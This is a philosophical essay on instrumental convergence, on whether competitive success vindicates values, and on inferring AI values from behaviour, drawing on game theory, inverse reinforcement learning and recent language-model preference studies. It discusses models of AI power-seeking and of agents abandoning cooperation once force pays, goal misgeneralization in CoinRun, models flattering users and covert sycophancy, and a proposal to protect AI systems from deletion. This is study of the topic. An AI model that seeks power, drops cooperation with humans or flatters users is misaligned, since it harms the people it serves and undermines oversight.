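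Agents can converge in this way without having any values in common. Imagine an agent in a corridor, with one room to its left and two to its right, that will stay forever in whichever room it picks. We know nothing about what it likes, so we draw a value for each room independently from the same continuous distribution (continuous so that we can ignore ties). Each room is equally likely to be the best, and two of the three are on the right, so in a large group of such agents, about two thirds would turn right.

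None of this makes the right-hand side better. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, and most agents turn right only because two of the rooms are there. If a builder replaced the left-hand room with three new ones, and we drew their values independently too, 3/5 of the agents would turn left.

Even agents with opposite values can turn the same way. If one agent values the left room at 5 and the two right rooms at 1 and 9, it turns right to get the 9. An agent with the opposite values, −5 for the left room and −1 and −9 for the right rooms, also turns right, to get the −1. This happens whenever the left room ranks second of the three, which is a third of the time.

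### How much convergence to expect

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test Omohundro's claim. They divided the universe into regions and let the agent's utility be the sum of the utilities it assigns to the state of each region:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. It can still benefit from extracting resources there if it eventually recovers whatever it used to extract them, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. It can then use those resources in regions it does care about, so taking them never leaves it worse off and often leaves it better off. In this model, a powerful agent has an incentive to reshape the region where humans live unless it cares about the state of that region, and perhaps even if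 it does.

The AI researcher Mark Waser suggested that intelligent systems would tend to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Agents in the model do trade and cooperate, but only as long as this gets them more than force would.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical about convergence. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to accumulate resources first. Gallow also thinks we shouldn't assume that an agent cares only about the state it ends up in, since a machine that loves calculating the digits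 of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize the Earth.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is just as likely to prefer either one, even if one of them would give her enormous power. With three or more acts, however, she is somewhat more likely to choose one whose outcome is predictable. An act that could lead to many different outcomes has an expected utility that averages over all of them, and averages are rarely extreme. If the value of each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

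$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is $\sigma$ for an act with one certain outcome, but only $\sigma/2$ for an act with four equally likely ones. The predictable act is therefore more often the best available (and more often the worst). The effect can be small. In an example from a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time.

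Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes several choices in a row. Sia tends to keep her present desires and to choose options that leave her more choices later. Suppose that every day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, she will wait on the first day with probability 9/10, for the same reason that most agents in the corridor turn right.

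An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also make it less likely to survive. Gallow also lets Sia choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. If she settles on a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to begin by playing roulette, because many plans begin that way and only one begins with the safe option. Gallow finds a bias towards only one of the means on Bostrom's list, preserving one's desires. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the prediction that a superintelligence would be catastrophic.

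A commenter on the draft objected that technology and resources are so useful because they increase the effect of everything an agent does afterwards, and that Gallow's examples leave this out. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with gaining power, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that any two *particular* plans can be equally likely to appeal to Sia even if almost all the best plans begin with better technology. This seems right, and the corridor is an example of it. So Gallow's result about pairs of plans doesn't rule out a strong tendency to seek power. The strength of that tendency depends on the choices an agent actually faces and on how it acquired its desires, since training doesn't pick them at random.

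Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes Bostrom's argument that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If I want to stay dry, I have a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if it is full of holes. Bostrom claims that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues that this depends on what "promote" means, and that neither of the two main kinds of account, one defining promotion in terms of probability and the other in terms of how an act fits a goal, supports Bostrom's conclusion.

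If promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, then whether an act promotes the goal depends on what we compare the act with. Buying every steelworks in Europe makes paperclips more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than running the existing factory properly. Sharadin leaves open that another account of promotion might rescue Bostrom's argument. Even without a general theory of promotion, we may be able to tell in a particular case that a machine would better achieve its goals with more computers.

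In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that no amount of computing power would let an agent list every possible obstacle to making paperclips, let alone eliminate them all. The agent would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, as well as every living human. Its solutions would also interfere with one another, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but the metal can rust. But an agent can want fewer obstacles without trying to remove them all, just as people save money without knowing everything that could go wrong.

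### What a useful thing inherits from its uses

Suppose instrumental convergence is as strong as Omohundro and Bostrom thought, and almost every capable agent would seek power. On their account, agents would seek it because it is useful for almost any goal, so whether power is worth having depends on the goals it serves.

A reason to pursue an end is usually also a reason to take the means to it, whether that reason comes from a desire or from an independent value. But Broome's example of killing yourself to avoid being hungry suggests that an objectionable means gets far less support than its end, or none. A means that is unlikely to work also gets less support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, a professor ought to review a book but almost certainly won't get round to it, and so has less reason to accept the commission than a reliable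 colleague does.

Suppose extra electricity would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal by 0.2, and let $V$ be how good it would be if the agent succeeded. As a means to that goal, the electricity is worth $0.2V$.

| What the agent is trying to do | Value of success | Value of its getting the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | 10 | 2 |
| Count grains of sand | 0 | 0 |
| Poison a reservoir | −10 | −2 |

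All three agents want the electricity, and it is equally useful to each. With a thousand of each, three thousand agents would want it, and the total value of their all getting it would still be zero. A means that nearly everyone needs is still justified only by the ends it serves, so being useful to nearly everyone doesn't make power or survival good in itself.

The fact that agents seek power isn't much evidence that power is good in itself, because they would seek it for its usefulness whether or not it had any further value. Some useful things may well be good in themselves too. Many people think knowledge and health are, but they need some other argument to show it, such as that understanding something is worthwhile even if we never use it.

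John Rawls's theory of justice, which Sharadin compares with Bostrom's argument, gives a central place to "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people want whatever else they want. Rawls already assumed that people are free and equal and that their plans for their lives matter, so he was not inferring what matters just from what everyone wants, though he might appear to have done so. That assumption is what makes everyone's need for an income more significant than a sand-counting machine's need for electricity.

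### Whether selection vindicates values

Another argument starts from competition between agents. Some values help the agents that hold them survive and spread, while others die out. The survival of a value may therefore be evidence that it is worth holding.

Heylighen describes how selection could produce values. A living thing has to keep repairing and rebuilding itself, so some things are good for it and others bad. Taste lets an animal spit out a bitter, poisonous berry before the berry harms it. Taste can be wrong, since some poisonous fruits are sweet, but animals that systematically misjudge what is good for them leave few descendants. Over billions of years, evolution has added more internal checks of this kind, and Heylighen thinks that human feelings about fairness and beauty are partly rooted in them. One could argue that such values, unlike a utility function that an engineer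 has just written, have passed a long and severe test.

They have passed a test of how well they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Heylighen thinks that natural selection also gave us the drive for dominance, which he blames for wars, coups and poisonings. AI systems face a different kind of selection, because people keep the ones they find useful. According to Heylighen this makes the systems submissive rather than power-hungry, but it also makes them flatter their users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. Parental love, the lust for power and flattery have all been successful in their own environments. If we approve of only the first, we are judging them by something other than success. (Some philosophers go further and argue that an evolutionary origin counts *against* our values.)

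Nick Land, a British philosopher, defended the goals that win out in competition in *Against Orthogonality*, a 2013 blog post. He accepted Omohundro's list of drives but denied that they were merely means to other goals. He argued that nature has never produced a final goal except when a means grew beyond its original use, so there are no real purposes apart from these drives. He added that an intelligence that works on making itself more intelligent will outcompete any that works on something else. If so, a universe with enough competition would contain no paperclip maximisers, because they would have spent time on paperclips that their rivals spent on becoming more intelligent.

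Land's claim about nature is partly true. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it helped to spread the parents' genes, and parents now care about their children for the children's sake. But this example counts against the view that only survival, resources and intelligence are real purposes, because a mother who would die for her child has a purpose that isn't on Omohundro's list, whatever its origin.

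A paperclip maximiser that understood Land's argument could spend its time on self-improvement too, and start making paperclips once it had no serious rivals. Some goals would still be a handicap in competition. A machine that cared about forests wouldn't burn them for fuel, and might lose to one that did. So Land may be right that fierce competition would eliminate many goals. But this would make the surviving goals good only if beating others makes a goal good, and the example of cancer cells, which outcompete healthy ones, suggests that it doesn't.

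### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments that are a more attractive example of selection, because the winner behaved rather decently. They used a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two collectors agree to swap stamps by post, and each can send either the promised stamp or an empty envelope. If both are honest, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each keeps his own stamp, which is worth only 1 to him. If just one cheats, he ends up with both stamps and a payoff of 5, while the other gets 0. In a single swap, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two self-interested collectors will both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3.

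If two agents swap repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Around 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play this game repeatedly against one another. The winner was the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. It never cheats first, retaliates at once, and cooperates again as soon as its opponent does. It can't outscore its opponent in any single match, but it won the tournaments because it and its opponents so often both scored well.

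Axelrod then simulated evolution by letting successful programs become more common in each generation. A program called Harrington did well for a while by cheating programs that didn't retaliate. Those programs gradually died out, and Harrington, with none left to exploit, died out too.

It is tempting to see this as a vindication of fairness and forgiveness. To see what it depends on, suppose that each collector cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. (This is harsher than Tit for Tat but makes the arithmetic easier.) Let $T$ be the payoff from cheating an honest partner, $R$ the payoff when both cooperate and $P$ the payoff when both cheat. The discount factor $\delta$ is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It may be below 1 because the collectors are impatient or because each swap might be their last. Cooperation is stable,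 meaning that neither gains by being the first to cheat, if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \;\geq\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Now imagine that a dealer starts paying extra for the two stamps as a pair, which raises the payoff from successful cheating to 9. The threshold rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. If the collectors' discount factor is 0.6, the dealer's arrival makes cheating the better policy:

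| Payoff from cheating an honest partner | Total from cooperating forever | Total from cheating now and being punished afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

(With the higher payoff, the collectors could do better still by taking turns to cheat, which would average 4.5 a round. If being cheated costs a collector 4 points, turn-taking averages only 2.5, and the threshold stays at 0.75.)

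The successful conduct has changed from honesty to cheating because a dealer made an offer. If success showed which conduct was worthwhile, keeping one's word would have stopped being worthwhile on Tuesday, when the dealer put up his sign. It is more natural to say that honesty is as valuable as before, but a collector now gives up more by being honest. Mutual cheating is also stable at *every* discount factor, since a collector who sends a stamp to a committed cheat gets 0 when he could have kept 1. So even with the original payoffs, stability doesn't favour honesty over mutual cheating.

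Language models have now played in tournaments of this kind. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against classic programs such as Tit for Tat, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against cheats, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did badly by it. In the harshest version, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, which is like a discount factor of 0.25. Cooperation usually needs a factor of at least 0.5 to be sustained, so it isn't surprising that cheating was the better strategy and that OpenAI's trusting models did poorly. The result is some evidence of how these models play, but it doesn't show that Google's models had better values. Nor would a win for OpenAI's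 models in a tournament with longer matches show that theirs were better.

Sometimes the winner isn't even a plausible model of good conduct. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs in an anniversary competition for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The programs recognised one another by their opening moves, and most then let a few favoured partners cheat them repeatedly. The favoured programs took the top places, and many of the team's other programs finished near the bottom.

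### What success can show

Success in a repeated game can show that a way of behaving is stable in a particular environment, or that it is mutually beneficial. At a discount factor of 0.6, if the collectors are always honest, each gets 7.5 in total, compared with 2.5 if they always cheat.

Contractarians, philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, think that moral rules are justified if following them is to everyone's advantage. For them, the difference between 7.5 and 2.5 is the kind of fact that justifies honesty, and not just a sign that honesty is justified. But they didn't learn from the tournament that mutual advantage justifies a rule. Someone has to believe that already before they can use the scores to tell which rules are justified.

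Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies similar reasoning to AI. She compares moral norms to the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately because both animals had to move quickly through water. Any social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. AI agents might come to share some of our norms for the same reason, as long as cooperation benefits both sides. Sekatskaya therefore proposes a social contract that would give such agents legal rights, including protection from deletion and ownership of the computers they run on. She argues that an AI would keep the contract because war is risky and it would need humans to maintain power grids and supply chains.

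She admits that an advanced system might eventually automate all of this. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent would then stop cooperating as soon as force served its goals better. If mutual advantage were the only justification for the rule against killing humans, the rule would then lose its justification, at least for the machine. Contractarians face the same difficulty about animals and severely disabled people, who may have little to offer in exchange for decent treatment. Some accept that such duties need another basis, and so give up the idea that mutual advantage is the whole of morality.

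An example from Sekatskaya suggests that most of us don't think our values depend on their usefulness. Sekatskaya thinks people with a moral sense would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about babies, even if they were offered a reward and had no consequences to fear, just as a mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child. They would refuse for the babies' sake, not because caring about babies had been a successful strategy.

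Cooperation that benefits both parties can also harm other people. Two companies that secretly agree to keep their prices high are in the same position as the stamp collectors. Each could gain for a while by undercutting the other, but holds back for fear of a price war. If their discount factor is high enough, their cooperation will be stable and will benefit both of them at their customers' expense.

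People who don't think success justifies anything still have reason to study what succeeds, because it affects how they should pursue the values they already have. For someone who wants collectors to be honest with one another, Axelrod's simulation suggests that never retaliating, though it may seem kindest, would mostly help programs like Harrington, which did well only while there were other programs it could cheat.

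## Whether behaviour shows which values an agent has

A stamp collector who always posts the stamps he promised may value honesty, or he may only want to keep a profitable trading partner. As long as cheating isn't profitable, both kinds of collector behave the same way, so nobody can tell them apart. Anyone who wants to treat the collector's conduct as a point in favour of honesty therefore first needs to know that he is pursuing honesty. This can be even harder to establish with a machine, because its training may have given it an objective that its designers didn't intend.

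### Revealed preference

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they buy. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that did not rely on psychology. If a shopper buys cheese when she could have afforded ham, she reveals a preference for the cheese. The theory requires only that she be consistent, so she mustn't buy the ham on another day when she could still have afforded the cheese. Later economists proved that if a record of purchases contains no such contradictions, including indirect ones that run through a chain of purchases, the shopper could have been maximising some utility function.

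In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that choices reflect more than preferences. Suppose two people learn that the police are torturing a prisoner, and both try to stop it. One acts because the news makes her ill, so she would be better off if the torture stopped. The other is no worse off himself but acts because he thinks the torture is wrong. Sen called this second motive commitment. An economist who infers preferences from choices will describe both people in the same way, even though a pill that removed the distress might satisfy the first and would be no use to the second.

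Sen later described a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the apple when it is the only one left. By Samuelson's test he is inconsistent, since he chose an apple over nothing and then nothing over an apple. But he doesn't want to take the last one. To see that he is consistent, we must already know that he cares about manners, which is the sort of thing his choices were supposed to reveal.

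False beliefs and habits also make it hard to infer values from behaviour. A man who picks a poisonous mushroom he thinks is safe doesn't prefer poison, and a woman who drives to her old office out of habit on the first day of a new job doesn't want her old job back. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) object to revealed preference on the same grounds. They argue that people sometimes fail to achieve a goal within their reach, and that this doesn't show they wanted to fail.

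An economist can use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, which is enough for predicting demand. If a machine prefers paperclips in this sense, it will probably keep choosing them, but we still don't know whether it wants them, is mistaken about them or is merely repeating a past choice.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the reverse, called inverse reinforcement learning. These algorithms take an observed policy and look for a reward function that would make that policy the best one to follow. This could be useful when people can do something well, such as driving, but can't write down exactly what they are trying to achieve.

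Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy earns a total of zero and is therefore optimal.

Ruling out zero leaves plenty of alternatives. Take any reward function $R$, give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and define

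$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ by doing $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a mouse can walk through a doorway to some cheese, or go straight to its nest, and that either ends the trial. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 at the start, 20 in the doorway, and 0 at the cheese and the nest.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
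|---|---|---|---|
| Start to doorway | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Doorway to cheese | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Start to nest | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

With the original rewards, going to the cheese is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going to the nest is worth 4. With the new rewards, going to the cheese is worth 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 and going to the nest is worth 2. The mouse should go to the cheese in both cases, even though the new rewards seem to describe a mouse that likes doorways and dislikes cheese.

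This works because whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving. The added terms cancel along any path that ends in a state with zero potential:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every path from the start therefore loses the same amount, here 2, so the best policy stays the same. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because both reward functions rank whole paths in the same order. It would mislead only someone who took the reward for a single step as a sign of what the mouse cares about.

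A more troublesome ambiguity is that the mouse would still have gone to the cheese if the nest had been worth 8, or −50. An experimenter can narrow down the nest's value by moving the cheese. Cheese $k$ steps away is worth $10 \times 0.9^{k-1}$. If the mouse goes for the cheese when it is nine steps away but not when it is ten, the nest must be worth between about 3.9 and 4.3. In general, if an agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments removes this kind of ambiguity. But the calculation assumed that the mouse plans perfectly and has a discount factor of 0.9. A mouse that forgot about the cheese after six steps would turn back early even if it valued its nest very little.

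### One policy, three agents

Armstrong and Mindermann studied what an agent's behaviour shows about its values when we don't know how rational the agent is. They represent an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

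Suppose a man takes his umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Here are two opposite reward functions he might have:

| Weather | Act | $R$ | $-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Takes umbrella | 1 | −1 |
| Rain | Leaves it | −1 | 1 |
| Dry | Takes umbrella | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | Leaves it | 1 | −1 |

At least three agents would behave as he does:

- A rational agent with reward $R$ wants to stay dry without carrying things needlessly, and picks the act with the higher reward.
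- An anti-rational agent with reward $-R$ wants to get soaked, and always picks the act with the lower reward.
- An indifferent agent gets no reward from anything, and takes an umbrella in the rain out of habit.

If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. So if a rational agent with some reward function fits the behaviour, an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward function fits it equally well. *Any* reward function fits if we allow a suitable planner. For example, the man may want only to become mayor and be completely confused about how to do it.

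More observation won't help, because all these agents would do the same thing in every kind of weather. A household robot could predict the man perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between holding an umbrella over him and turning a hose on him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever such a robot does, its result falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some possible reward function.

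They describe their finding as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". This stretches Hume's point, since what the man wants is a fact about him, not a claim about what ought to be the case.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, the anti-rational agent is almost as simple as the rational one, because its program needs only two extra minus signs.

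The indifferent agent may be a simpler explanation than either. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The indifferent agent's program is close to that minimum because it contains the policy and almost nothing else. The same is true of an agent that wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing, even when it misspeaks.

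A believable account of a person has to be longer because it must also specify which of their acts are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are. In one experiment, for instance, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of what those people wanted would have to separate the influence of the digits from their liking for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable account is longer, but don't claim to have proved it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the believable account would be the shortest.

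*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the paper, compares this with two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No data could ever favour one version over the other, but physicists could use either. The robot can't do the same, because it has to choose between the umbrella and the hose.

One objection is that the anti-rational agent isn't a real possibility. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't attribute beliefs and desires to anyone unless we take them to be mostly rational. It seems right that wanting something involves tending to do what one thinks will bring it about, in which case a man who reliably keeps himself dry doesn't want to be wet. Similarly, a chess program that minimises a score has the same objective as one that maximises the negative of that score.

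Davidson's principle doesn't tell us which acts to count as the exceptions. A man who smokes every day and says he wants to give up may be rational and like cigarettes, or he may want to be healthy and have a bad habit. People often agree about such cases even though behaviour and simplicity don't settle them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and think machines would need some too.

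### Varying the environment

Many doubts about what an agent wants arise because two possible goals have always led to the same actions. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so nobody watching could have told whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand wall. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Agents trained with the coin moved in a small share of levels missed it much less often.

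*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, November 2025) uses a similar design to test how language models interpret people's choices. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might, for example, always pick an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would pick an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

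Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the predictions matched the user's apparent moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The rest of the time, they followed the superficial feature. The number of examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the match rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

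All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. It also isn't clear that the models were wrong, since the user's choices fitted both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting by the deeper value isn't always reasonable. Guessing that someone cares about harm because they keep choosing the harmless assistant requires an assumption about what people tend to care about, which even forty such choices can't confirm.

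Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues face a related difficulty in learning how much weight different agents give to different values. They decide in advance which values are relevant, use demonstrations to learn what each value amounts to in practice, and treat an agent's overall reward as a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ measures how well an act serves value $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the agent gives that value. They tried the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the quickest road is usually also the cheapest, a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save money will mostly take the same roads, and an observer can tell them apart only at junctions where they choose differently.

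### Separating values from beliefs and mistakes

Other researchers try to measure some of what Armstrong and Mindermann put into the planner. Suppose a language model must decide whether to diagnose a patient with heart disease. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the disease, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a real case, and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Diagnosing the disease has the lower expected cost if

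$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A model that gives a disease a probability of 20% and still diagnoses it must treat a missed case as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. At 80%, the same diagnosis would make sense even if a missed case were only a third as bad as a false alarm. We can infer little about the model's priorities from the diagnosis unless we know the probability it gave the disease.

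In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for diagnoses and, separately, for the probability that the patient had the condition. They then worked out how much weight on each kind of diagnostic error would best explain the diagnoses. They tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on four medical problems. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of weights, though not perfectly, but all the models had trouble describing the weights that best explained their own decisions. The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. The results hardly changed when Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability in other ways.

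In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study mistakes in planning. They had models play three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. From the models' moves, they estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how far ahead it planned, how often it repeated its last move, and how often it acted at random. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of the same preferences.

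The preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But what the researchers inferred from one game helped predict play in the others, so it probably captured something stable. Their method works because it allows for only a few ways of departing from perfect planning. It rules out an agent that reliably does what it likes least, which is a reasonable assumption but not one the researchers could have learned from the games.

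We can also look inside a machine. In a 2023 study of a neural network trained to find cheese in mazes, researchers identified eleven components that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly control where the network went by altering them. This is better evidence of a goal than successful runs alone, because it shows that the network's representation of the cheese's position helps determine its route. The evidence still needs interpretation, since the network also pursued other targets in other situations. Large language models are much more complicated, and nobody has found a part of one that lists what it values.

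### What language models say and what they choose

We could also ask an agent what it values. If the man with the umbrella says he hates getting wet, that should settle the question, as long as he is sincere and understands his own motives. These assumptions are less safe for a language model, which learned to talk about values from human writing and may have been further trained in how to describe itself.

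In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) borrowed from economics the distinction between *stated* preferences, such as the principles a model endorses in general terms, and *revealed* preferences, which appear in its decisions in particular situations. How well the two agree depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once by asking which of two values mattered more and again by seeing which value won in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

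When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely between them. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "depends" or "equal" to the general questions and ignored those answers, which presumably removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. But when they also allowed such answers in the dilemmas, many models hardly ever took a side, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none.

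Answering a written dilemma is not much of a choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, for example, researchers told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the model had no reason to think this was true. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they had chosen. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs like this than for creative ones like inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text to write was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models.

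The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given two otherwise similar questions, a typical model would avoid the uncomfortable one about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, but it could equally come from a concern not to hurt people, or from training that made the models cautious about sensitive subjects. Likewise, a model that avoids long lists of conversions may dislike tedium, may be imitating people who do, or may have learned that long lists lead to errors. Anyone who wants to know what the models value has to decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't, because they use "preference" only for a disposition to choose.

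They also found that more capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the experiment with questions, the correlation between capability and circular choices was −0.67. Some models, however, strongly tended to pick whichever option came in a certain position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. In an experiment with tasks from different occupations, leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

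If a model wanted an outcome, we might expect it to work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ranked outcomes by each model's choices between pairs of them, then gave the model tasks that had either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the consequence. Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome was attached to it. The work was no better when the outcome was high-ranked. The models may have been doing their best in both cases, but the result gives some reason to doubt that such a ranking shows what a model is trying to bring about.

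### Whether the preferences survive a change of setting

A person who prefers tea to coffee usually still does when someone rephrases the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested five language models for this stability, using more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had "better vibes". The researchers asked the question either on its own or as part of a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They didn't tell the models to play a character.

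For one Llama model, changing only the wording of the question made a statistically significant difference in 10% of the comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37%. So a preference can be stable across rewordings and still depend heavily on the task.

In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a dollar to a nuclear war. The overall order was very similar in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.96. The details were less stable. On average, about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, and for a typical pair the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest. (Some of the most extreme changes may be artefacts, because a ratio of two utilities becomes very unstable when one of them is close to zero.)

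A model's choices can also depend on the language and scenario used. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, among 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term benefits, changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

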